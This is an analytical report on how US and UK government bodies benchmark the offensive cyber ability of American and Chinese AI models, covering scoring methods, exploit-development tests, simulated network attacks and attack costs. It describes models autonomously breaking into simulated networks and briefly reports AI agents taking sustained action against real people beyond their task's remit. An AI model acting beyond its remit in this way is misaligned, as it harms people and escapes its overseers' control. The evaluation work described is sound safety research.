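# Comparing States by the Cyber Capability of Their AI Models

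## What it means to compare states by their AI models

General-purpose AI models can now do part of a hacker's work. They find flaws in software, write code to exploit them and, in simulated networks, break into one machine after another without human direction. An American and a British government body test models for this ability and publish the results. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also groups the models by country. It combines each model's test results into a single ability score, plots the scores against release dates, and draws one trend line for American models and another for models from the People's Republic of China. The distance between the lines along the time axis is the lag, meaning the time between a leading model's release and the release of a later model that matches its scores. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated the Chinese lag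 at about eight months across five fields, including cyber. A chart for cyber alone followed in July.

American officials cite these results as a ranking of countries, even when one company's models represent a whole country. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." On X he singled out cyber as a particular weakness, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*.

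The same thing happened in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the best American models at hacking tasks, and Lutnick said on X that the United States continues to lead in frontier AI. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, backed him and said the panic over Kimi had to stop, according to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026). Sacks had helped to start that panic about a week earlier, on 17 July, when he warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Neither country can have gained or lost much in a week, but Sacks based his warning on a leaderboard for front-end coding (the visible parts of websites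 and apps) and his later reassurance on a hacking test.

Journalists and legislators also judge nations by their AI models. The day after Kimi K3 came out, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In a letter to Lutnick that month, Senator Tom Cotton called the United States the leader in the most advanced closed models but found "alarming gaps" elsewhere (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to turn software flaws into weapons. He warned that certain nations and groups could now carry out complex hacking, the Associated Press reported in *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

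All such comparisons are meant to assess a state's AI-cyber potential, meaning what it could achieve in offensive cyber operations with the AI models it can use. Nobody can measure this potential directly. A model's test score is a proxy for it, and is only as useful as the connection between the score and that potential is strong.

### Models, access and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. The date matters because rankings change quickly. According to the Associated Press, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

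Models also differ in who holds their parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model produces. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. The parameters of a closed model stay with its developer, and everyone else has API access, which means they send requests to the developer's service on terms that the developer sets and can withdraw. A closed model's provider can also run system-level safeguards around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitoring that catches abusive customers. These are separate from refusals, which developers train into the model itself. For the July 2026 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do, so the published scores describe the models without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers.

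The tests consist of offensive cyber tasks, which are tasks an attacker would have to do. Some are narrow, such as finding the flaw in a program, working out what a program does without its source code, or breaking a weak cipher. Many come from "capture the flag" contests, in which the solver must break into a system to recover a hidden string of text. Others put the model inside a cyber range, a simulated computer network where it can attempt a multi-step attack, from gaining initial access to reaching the final objective.

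A language model on its own only produces text, so testers wrap it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act, look at the result and act again. They also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt and serves as a measure of the computing used. Budgets differ widely. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) allowed 2.5 million tokens for each of five attempts at a narrow task and 100 million for a single run through a cyber range. CAISI's May evaluation allowed one million tokens, weighted by its own formula, for its main set of cyber puzzles.

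Elicitation means choosing the scaffold, budget, prompts and number of attempts so that a model shows its full ability. Testers seldom do all they could. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test recorded and what a determined user could get from the same model. UK AISI, for example, did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated their ability.

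### The two testing bodies

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it CAISI and, as Carvao (2025) observed at the time, shifted its emphasis from safety to secure innovation. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the evaluations that officials quoted in 2025 and July 2026 carry the older name. Its mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems and the state of international competition. CAISI was therefore doing work the government had assigned it when it interpreted a single Chinese release in November 2025 as a sign of growing depth in China's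 AI sector.

The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023. Its July 2026 analysis found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, whereas CAISI compares models by country. The two comparisons currently overlap because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, so readers easily confuse them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, for example, presented the British figure and CAISI's national trend lines as part of one pattern. The two gaps would diverge if an American company released its best model for download or a Chinese company kept its best one closed.

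CAISSI therefore belongs to a government that has a stake in the ranking, and its position has become less secure. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned, and it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article also quotes two former officials as saying that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. None of this shows that anyone has distorted a score, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 is somewhat more credible because a second government endorsed it.

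### Three routes to a model

A state can obtain a model in three ways, only one of which depends on the developer's nationality. Sorting models by their developers' nationality therefore counts only the models that each state's own companies make.

A domestic developer can give its government access to model versions that the public cannot see, so the government may have more capability than any public score shows. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often handed over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing differs from operational use, but the two can overlap. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, using a restricted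 model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. Sacks said in July that the American lead is larger when unreleased models are counted. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check this, and they know even less about what Chinese laboratories hold back.

A state can also download an open-weight model. It needs enough computing hardware to run the model, which is a substantial requirement for one the size of Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters), but it needs nobody's permission, and nobody can take the copy back. Discussing Kimi K3 in his newsletter (*Import AI 465*), Jack Clark describes such releases as adding to the "sovereign intelligence" of anyone who can run the model. National trend lines are most misleading for open-weight models. A strong Chinese open-weight model raises China's line on CAISI's chart, but from the day its weights are released it is also available to the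 United States and to every state without a line on the chart, including Britain, which runs one of the two testing bodies.

Finally, a state can use a foreign company's model through API access. This is the cheapest and least dependable option. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that a White House directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Customers who had built on those models had to stop using them. Domestic developers can also use foreign access to build their own models. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Beijing rejects the charge.

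### The case for using scores anyway

Other ways of comparing states' cyber capability are poor. States hide their hacking units, and outsiders usually learn what a unit can do only after a victim has found an intrusion and someone has worked out who was behind it, by which time the information is old. By contrast, testers can score a new AI model within weeks of its release, or before it, and can give an American and a Chinese model the same tasks.

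The better tests also correct for developers' self-promotion. DeepSeek's own figures for its V4 Pro model implied that it matched American models about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to one that was eight months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and used the same scaffolds and token budgets for every model. It also included tests that it keeps private so that developers cannot easily train on them, though this means outsiders cannot repeat those tests.

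Comparing models is also useful because a model's ability limits what anyone can do by relying on it. If no available model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, no state will automate that step with one, however skilled its officers are. Rising scores can also give defenders warning. UK AISI tre ​ats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed systems can repair their networks before similar abilities become available to everyone without safeguards. The developer's nationality hardly matters for that purpose, because defenders want to know what some attacker could soon do, and a score is a fairly good guide to that. Lutnick's claim was about which country is ahead, which takes much more evidence than model scores to establish.

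Publicity and speed are also weaker advantages than they were. In August 2026 the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI had stopped publishing its results (Khanna 2026), and in November ABC News still said the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some findings do become public. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cited a NIST estimate for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model launched in August.

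### Four links from a score to an operation

Inferring a state's AI-cyber potential from a test score relies on four assumptions. An error in any of them need not change how two states rank if it affects both equally. For example, if every model scores a fifth too low, the order stays the same. Errors that affect only one state can distort the comparison, and there is no general reason to expect them to cancel out.

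1. The recorded score reflects the model's real ability. This fails when a poor scaffold or a small token budget holds the model back, and it fails in the other direction when the model met the test's answers during training.

2. The ability stays as it was when tested. Post-training, the further training that a developer or anyone else with the weights can do on a finished model, may produce a stronger attacker than the one the testers saw.

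3. The state can use the model. A company may refuse a government's business, another government may forbid the sale, and a state that has downloaded the weights may lack the chips to run them.

4. Use produces operational results. Real networks have defenders who react, which most test networks lack, and an intrusion that matters to a state also takes people who know which target to choose and what to do once inside.

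## Government benchmark scores for American and Chinese models

CAISI builds its national trend lines from a table of passes and failures, with a row for each model and a column for each task. Some cells are empty because CAISI has not run every model on every test. To get one score per model, CAISI uses a version of item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. Psychologists developed IRT for exams, where it lets examiners compare two students who sat different papers, provided that enough other students sat both.

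### From answers to a score

CAISI chose a simple form of IRT, which describes each model by one number, its ability θ, and each task by one number, its difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half of the time, and its chances approach certainty as the task gets easier. The equation can also be written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, as p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the better model's odds are e^(θ₁ − θ₂) times the weaker model's, however hard the task is.

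CAISI then converts θ to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point gap multiplies the odds by ten. In general, a gap multiplies the odds by 10^(gap/400), so a 200-point gap roughly triples them.

Using a single number for a model's ability relies on the strong assumption that a model which is better at one task is better at all of them, and by the same factor. CAISI justifies this choice by its simplicity and strong predictive performance. The simplification is reasonable for a chart that places 35 models on one axis, but some of the cyber results below do not fit the assumption well.

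In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field. Cyber therefore makes up a fifth of the overall score, however many hacking tasks the models attempted. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, added a separate IRT fit for cyber, based on four benchmarks. The two older ones, Cybench and CVE-Bench, help to place earlier models on the scale, while the published results for current models come from the two newer ones.

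CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges that CAISI took from a training platform at Arizona State University. The score is the share of challenges solved.

ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, covers a much narrower skill. Its 41 tasks all concern flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each task, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 flags per flaw. It earns the early flags for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and later ones for reading and writing memory at will and controlling what the program does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome of an exploit, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. CAISI reports the percentage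 of all flags that a model captured. Because the patch reveals where the flaw is, ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit a known weakness but not how well it can find one.

### From a score to a lag in months

CAISI counts a model as a frontier model for its country if it scores higher than every earlier model by that country's developers. It fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, which marks when leading models began to reason before answering.

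To measure how far a single Chinese model lags, CAISI finds the earlier American model with about the same score and counts the months between their releases, so it does not need the lines. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, which gives the lag of eight months.

Both methods are coarse because the number of American models to match against is limited, so the estimated lag can easily be off by a month or two. The lag that CAISI measures at a model's release is also the shortest it will ever be for that model. When GLM-5.2 appeared on 16 June 2026, its cyber score matched that of a four-month-old American model. By the middle of July, just before Kimi K3 came out, that American model was five months old.

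The definition of the frontier has also shifted. CAISI's May chart covered publicly released models, but the July tables include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders. Including restricted models makes the comparison a better measure of what American developers can build, but a worse measure of what most Americans can use.

### A worked example with DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points overall and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about once in 15 attempts. CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio probably lies between 11 and 18.

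The May report has only one current cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of its challenges and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32%. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a challenge were therefore about 2.45 (71 to 29), roughly five times DeepSeek's odds of about 0.47 (32 to 68).

The factors of 14 and five are not strictly comparable, so they do not establish that DeepSeek is closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. IRT calculates odds task by task, whereas 71% and 32% are averages over tasks of mixed difficulty, and averaging shrinks the ratio. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy and half are hard, and the stronger model has 14 times the weaker model's odds of solving each one. If the weaker model solves 67% of the easy tasks and 7% of the hard ones, the stronger model would solve about 97% and 50%. Their averages would be 37% and 73%, which give an odds ratio of less than five.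 DeepSeek's result on CTF-Archive-Diamond is therefore compatible with a cyber gap as large as the overall gap or a smaller one.

DeepSeek's 32% is also partly an estimate. CAISI ran the model on a subset of the challenges and used IRT to impute the full score. This saves a lot of computing, but it assumes that the same challenges are hard for DeepSeek as for other models. The July report still includes the imputed score and has no ExploitBench result for DeepSeek, so CAISI has little evidence about the cyber ability of the model behind its best-known lag figure.

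The overall eight-month lag is a poor guide to the cyber lag because it combines fields in which DeepSeek had almost caught up with others in which it was far behind. In mathematics, DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5.5, scoring 97% against 100% on one set of contest problems, but skill at such problems is of little use to a state that wants to break into networks. In abstract reasoning, DeepSeek scored 46% against 79%.

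### Exploit development from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.2 is a model by Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. As of June 2026, GLM-5.2 was therefore six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber, so using the overall figure for cyber would overstate the lag by half.

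The July report gives these results for the two newer cyber tests:

| Model | Developer | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | no result | 32% (imputed) |

Both Chinese models score below all three American models on every test where they have a result, so the order of the countries does not depend on the choice of test. The American models rank differently from test to test, so a single score per model would hide differences between the parts of cyber ability. Opus 4.8 is almost level with GPT-5.5 at building exploits but 22 points behind it on the capture-the-flag challenges. Mythos Preview leads clearly on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 leads slightly on the challenges, though that lead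 may be due to chance.

This became a practical problem two weeks later, when UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3. Because of how the model was hosted at the time, they could run only some of their cyber evaluations. They estimated Kimi K3's position on the cyber trend chart from ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider margin of error. All the other models on the chart had results from more tasks in more areas of hacking. The wider margin covers chance variation on the 41 tasks, but not the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at exploiting V8 than at other kinds of hacking. The example of Opus 4.8 shows how large such differences can be. The joint assessment also included a simulated network attack, in which Kimi K3 again trailed the best American models, so a second kind of test supports its basic finding.

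Kimi K3 captured 32% of the ExploitBench flags, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, which the two institutes did not name. The gap was wider at the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 did not achieve on any of the 41 tasks and the leading American models achieved on 20 on average. A crash or partial control of memory is often only a step towards a usable exploit, so a model that captures many early flags but never the last may be of limited value to an attacker on its own. Kimi K3 may still have some ability to reach the last stage, since a model with a true success rate of up to about 7% could plausibly have failed on all 41 tasks. The difference was still large, and Lutnick had some reason to draw comfort from it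 in July.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, and CAISI published its assessment of the model on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). According to The Straits Times, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks to date and put it around four months behind the leading American systems. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April, four months before GLM-5.3.

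A third government has since tested GLM-5.3. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published ExploitBench results based on one attempt per task and at most 300 exchanges. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives an average of 8.34 points out of 16 (52%) for GLM-5.3 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven tasks and GLM-5.2 on none. The report also cites GLM-5.3 scores of about 9.8 points (61%) from CAISI and about 8.7 from Z.ai. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, which probably explains at least part of its higher score.

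The Japanese institute nearly published the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points, far below its predecessor, and the logs showed that it had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three scaffold settings that govern how the model's reasoning is handled, retested both Chinese models, and got the results above. To guard against such failures, CAISI downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs them on servers it rents, using the developer's recommended settings, including those for preserving the model's reasoning. It also checks that it can reproduce some of the developer's published results, but those checks use question-and-answer tests and might miss a fault in how tools are handled.

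Even without such a fault, a model's score on this benchmark varies between evaluations. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July, 24% in the joint assessment of 23 July, and 17.5% and then 21% in Japan. Differences of a few points between two models therefore mean little. This variation is far too small to explain the gap of almost 36 points between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview in the July table, or the rise from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

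Part of that rise may also come from memorisation, because the flaws in ExploitBench are public and, as the Japanese institute points out, a model may have seen the patches or even working exploits during training. Z.ai reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2, but it published ExploitBench scores when it launched GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer that advertises a benchmark result has an incentive to train for that benchmark. Memorised answers are unlikely to account for the whole improvement, because company tests on other tasks also found GLM-5.3 unusually strong. But the scores do not show how much of the improvement would carry over to software other than V8 or to unpublished flaws. The Japanese tests also ran V8 without the browser's other defences, such as the sandbox that confines a compromised process, so a model that took over V8 in these tests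 would still have to get past those defences to take over a real user's computer.

### British results and the cost of a solved task

UK AISI's narrow tasks are a useful check because the institute built its own test suite and does not use IRT to estimate the lag. It compares average success rates to find the closed models that performed about as well. The published comparison uses 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice with one to three years of experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten years.

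On these tasks GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. CAISI, which used different tasks, budgets and methods, had also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. This agreement is the best available evidence that the four-month figure is more than an accident of test design. The British suite has only eight expert tasks, so it provides rather little evidence about the most difficult work. UK AISI also repeated the comparison with its full suite of 96 tasks and a larger budget of 50 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.2 still matched the same models.

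In the British institute's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025, putting it five months behind American models. CAISI puts it eight months behind. One obvious explanation for the difference is that the British figure covers only hacking, while CAISI's covers five fields. But the institutes also used different hacking tasks, and on CAISI's, the model did no better than GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Five months is the better estimate for cyber, but it is not firm.

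UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has shortened. The institute warned in July that this did not show whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3's performance suggests that they could, at least in exploit development, and within about the same time.

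The Chinese models were also much cheaper to use. UK AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, at the prices the developers advertise:

| Pair of models with similar scores | Closed American model | Open-weight Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 per task | $6.12 per task |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 per task | $0.28 per task |

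One solved task with Opus 4.5 costs about as much as 45 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek solves a task once in 20 attempts, 45 independent attempts at the same price would give it about a 90% chance of at least one success. An attacker can often tolerate 44 failures if they do not alert anyone, so comparing models at equal numbers of attempts may understate what a cheap model can do.

The price advantage is smaller against cheap American models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 needed more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the first level of ExploitBench and was cheaper only because of its lower price per token ($3.70 against $7.26). The full set of 41 tasks cost about $680 and took 74 hours to run. That is a trivial sum for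 a state to spend on a single target. Prices begin to matter when an agency wants to run a model against thousands of programs, and an agency that runs open weights on its own hardware pays for chips and electricity instead of the advertised rate.

### A steady lag and a growing gap

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticized CAISI's May chart, reading its trend lines as a claim that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. It pointed out that the gap had stayed roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and added that CAISI likely has its own political agenda.

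CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is a partial answer because it means that nobody dropped a test after DeepSeek did well on it. The suite could still have favoured American models from the beginning, and it has changed since. The July report has no test of abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had trailed badly, and it adds ExploitBench. The overall lags of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six months for GLM-5.2 therefore come from different sets of tests, and the change may account for some of the apparent Chinese progress between them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests, which is close to both.

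CAISI also offers little evidence that the lines diverge. Its July report draws a 95% confidence band around each line but doesn't give the slopes or test whether they differ. Neither the May chart nor the Artificial Analysis index is about cyber, so the dispute bears only indirectly on hacking.

The two charts may be compatible, because the size of a gap depends on the unit. Suppose one model scores 50% on a test and its rival 70%, and a year later they score 75% and 95%. An index that averages percentages would show a constant gap of 20 points. Measured in odds, the rival's advantage would have grown from a factor of about 2.3 to about 6.3, so a chart on CAISI's scale would show the gap widening.

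A lag in months has a similar weakness. If the American frontier rises by r points a month, a country that follows L months behind is r × L points short of it. In CAISI's May figures, GPT-5 scored about 800 points in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 in April 2026, so r was roughly 58. At that rate, an eight-month lag corresponds to a 14-fold difference in odds. At half the rate the difference would be less than fourfold, and at double the rate about 200-fold. If the frontier speeds up, a country with a constant lag falls further behind in ability.

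A country's lag in months can shrink while its gap in points grows. If the frontier rose by 30 points a month one year and by 70 the next, a country that cut its lag from eight months to four would go from 240 points behind to 280. Something like this may have happened in cyber in the first half of 2026. UK AISI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models fell, and GLM-5.2 was four months behind in June. But those four months included all of the April jump, which UK AISI counts among the largest it has ever observed. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which predates the jump, but scored little more than a third as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

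In September the estimated lag for GLM-5.3 was again about four months, but the practical situation had changed considerably because an open-weight model could apparently match the American models of April, which none could do in June. The lag in months is useful to a defender working out how much time there is to prepare. Comparing what two countries' models can do on the same day requires the difference in scores, preferably with the number of tasks on which each model achieved arbitrary code execution.

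## Simulated network attacks

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program on one machine. To steal a company's research, the attacker then has to find passwords, move to other machines and work out where the valuable data is. Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out such an attack on its own. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with about 20 computers and servers on four subnets (separate sections of the network). The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

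*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The model starts with access to a company's network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. It uses Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and the scaffold condenses the record of a long run so that the model can continue. According to TechInformed, the chain begins with scouting the network and exploiting web applications, followed by stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. The last stages include tampering with the company's software build system. The later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has probably done less than half of the work.

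Two models with similar scores on single tasks can perform very differently on a cyber range, because small differences in reliability compound over a long chain of steps. If a model had the same chance p of passing each step and a single failure ended the run, it would complete all 32 steps with probability p^32. That is 52% for a model that passes each step 98% of the time, 19% at 95% and 3% at 90%. In real runs, a model can retry a failed step, so one failure does not necessarily end the run.

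### Results on The Last Ones

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports better results for a later version, which also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs when the institute first tested it. In the later figures, it completed the simulation three times. The results for the Chinese models come from UK AISI's analysis of open-weight models and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, both from July.

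| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | none of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not stated | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Leading American models in July (unnamed) | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | fewer than Sonnet 4.5 | none reported |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none reported |
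| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

With only ten runs per model, many of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.5's improvement from two completed runs to three is not meaningful evidence of greater ability. Mythos Preview's improvement from three to six would be weak evidence by itself, but the later version also completed a range on which the earlier one had failed. Versions of a model that share a name can therefore differ considerably in ability.

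The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models is harder to attribute to chance. The two best American results total 13 completed runs out of 20, compared with one out of ten for Kimi K3. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons. Picking the two best American results exaggerates the gap a little, but the leading American models also averaged more steps than Kimi K3.

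Kimi K3's average of 17 steps includes the one run it completed, so its other nine runs averaged about 15. By the same calculation, the seven runs that Mythos Preview failed to complete in April averaged about 18. The two models' unsuccessful runs were therefore fairly similar, and most of Mythos Preview's advantage came from completing the second half of the chain more often.

There appears to be no public result for GLM-5.3 on The Last Ones, possibly because the model came out in August, when UK AISI had trouble with its own tests. AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. In simulations run by the security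 company Irregular, GLM-5.3 could complete some multi-stage attacks, but those results do not show how the model would score on UK AISI's test.

### Why the lag is longer on the range

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's narrow tasks, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The difference between the two lags reflects one model generation and about five steps on the range. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and that it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short even of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best American models for hacking when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on this range must therefore be more than seven months, which is outside the four to seven months in the institute's headline.

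Kimi K3 did slightly better than the five-month-old Opus 4.6, with 17 steps against 16, so it lagged by roughly five months on the range.

UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges. In May it had two, compared with about 95 narrow tasks. One awkward step in one network can hold back a model that would do well elsewhere, although the institute says its other ranges gave broadly similar results for the Chinese models.

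It is also unclear whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan. A failure can be easy to misread. Mythos Preview did not complete the Cooling Tower range in its first attempts, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so those attempts did not test its ability to attack the industrial equipment. There is some outside evidence that GLM-5.2 has trouble with long plans. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often got through reconnaissance or an early exploit but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios.

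A state's staff could compensate for some of a model's failures more easily than others. An experienced officer could help a model past one difficult step and then let it continue, but a model that keeps losing track of its plan would need supervision throughout, which removes much of the benefit of automation. The Last Ones tests models working alone, so it may understate what a state with skilled staff could do with a model like GLM-5.2.

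### Repeated attempts and the cost of success

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, one run will probably fail, but seven runs give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and 22 runs give a 90% chance. A model that succeeds 60% of the time has a better than 90% chance with three runs. On an unguarded network, the less reliable model can therefore get the same result if it is run more times.

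Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is wide, from roughly 0.3% to 45%. A 90% chance of at least one success would take four runs at the top of that interval and almost 800 at the bottom.

Even 800 runs would not be expensive for a state. At the prices UK AISI used, a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Kimi K3 cost as much as GLM-5.2, 22 runs would cost about $1,000 and 800 runs about $37,000.

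The price of a run can still mislead, because an attacker may need several runs to succeed. With a success rate of p, one success takes 1/p runs on average, so the expected cost per success is the price of a run divided by p. A model that costs $85 a run and succeeds 60% of the time costs about $142 per success. One that costs $46 a run and succeeds 10% of the time costs $460 per success, more than three times as much.

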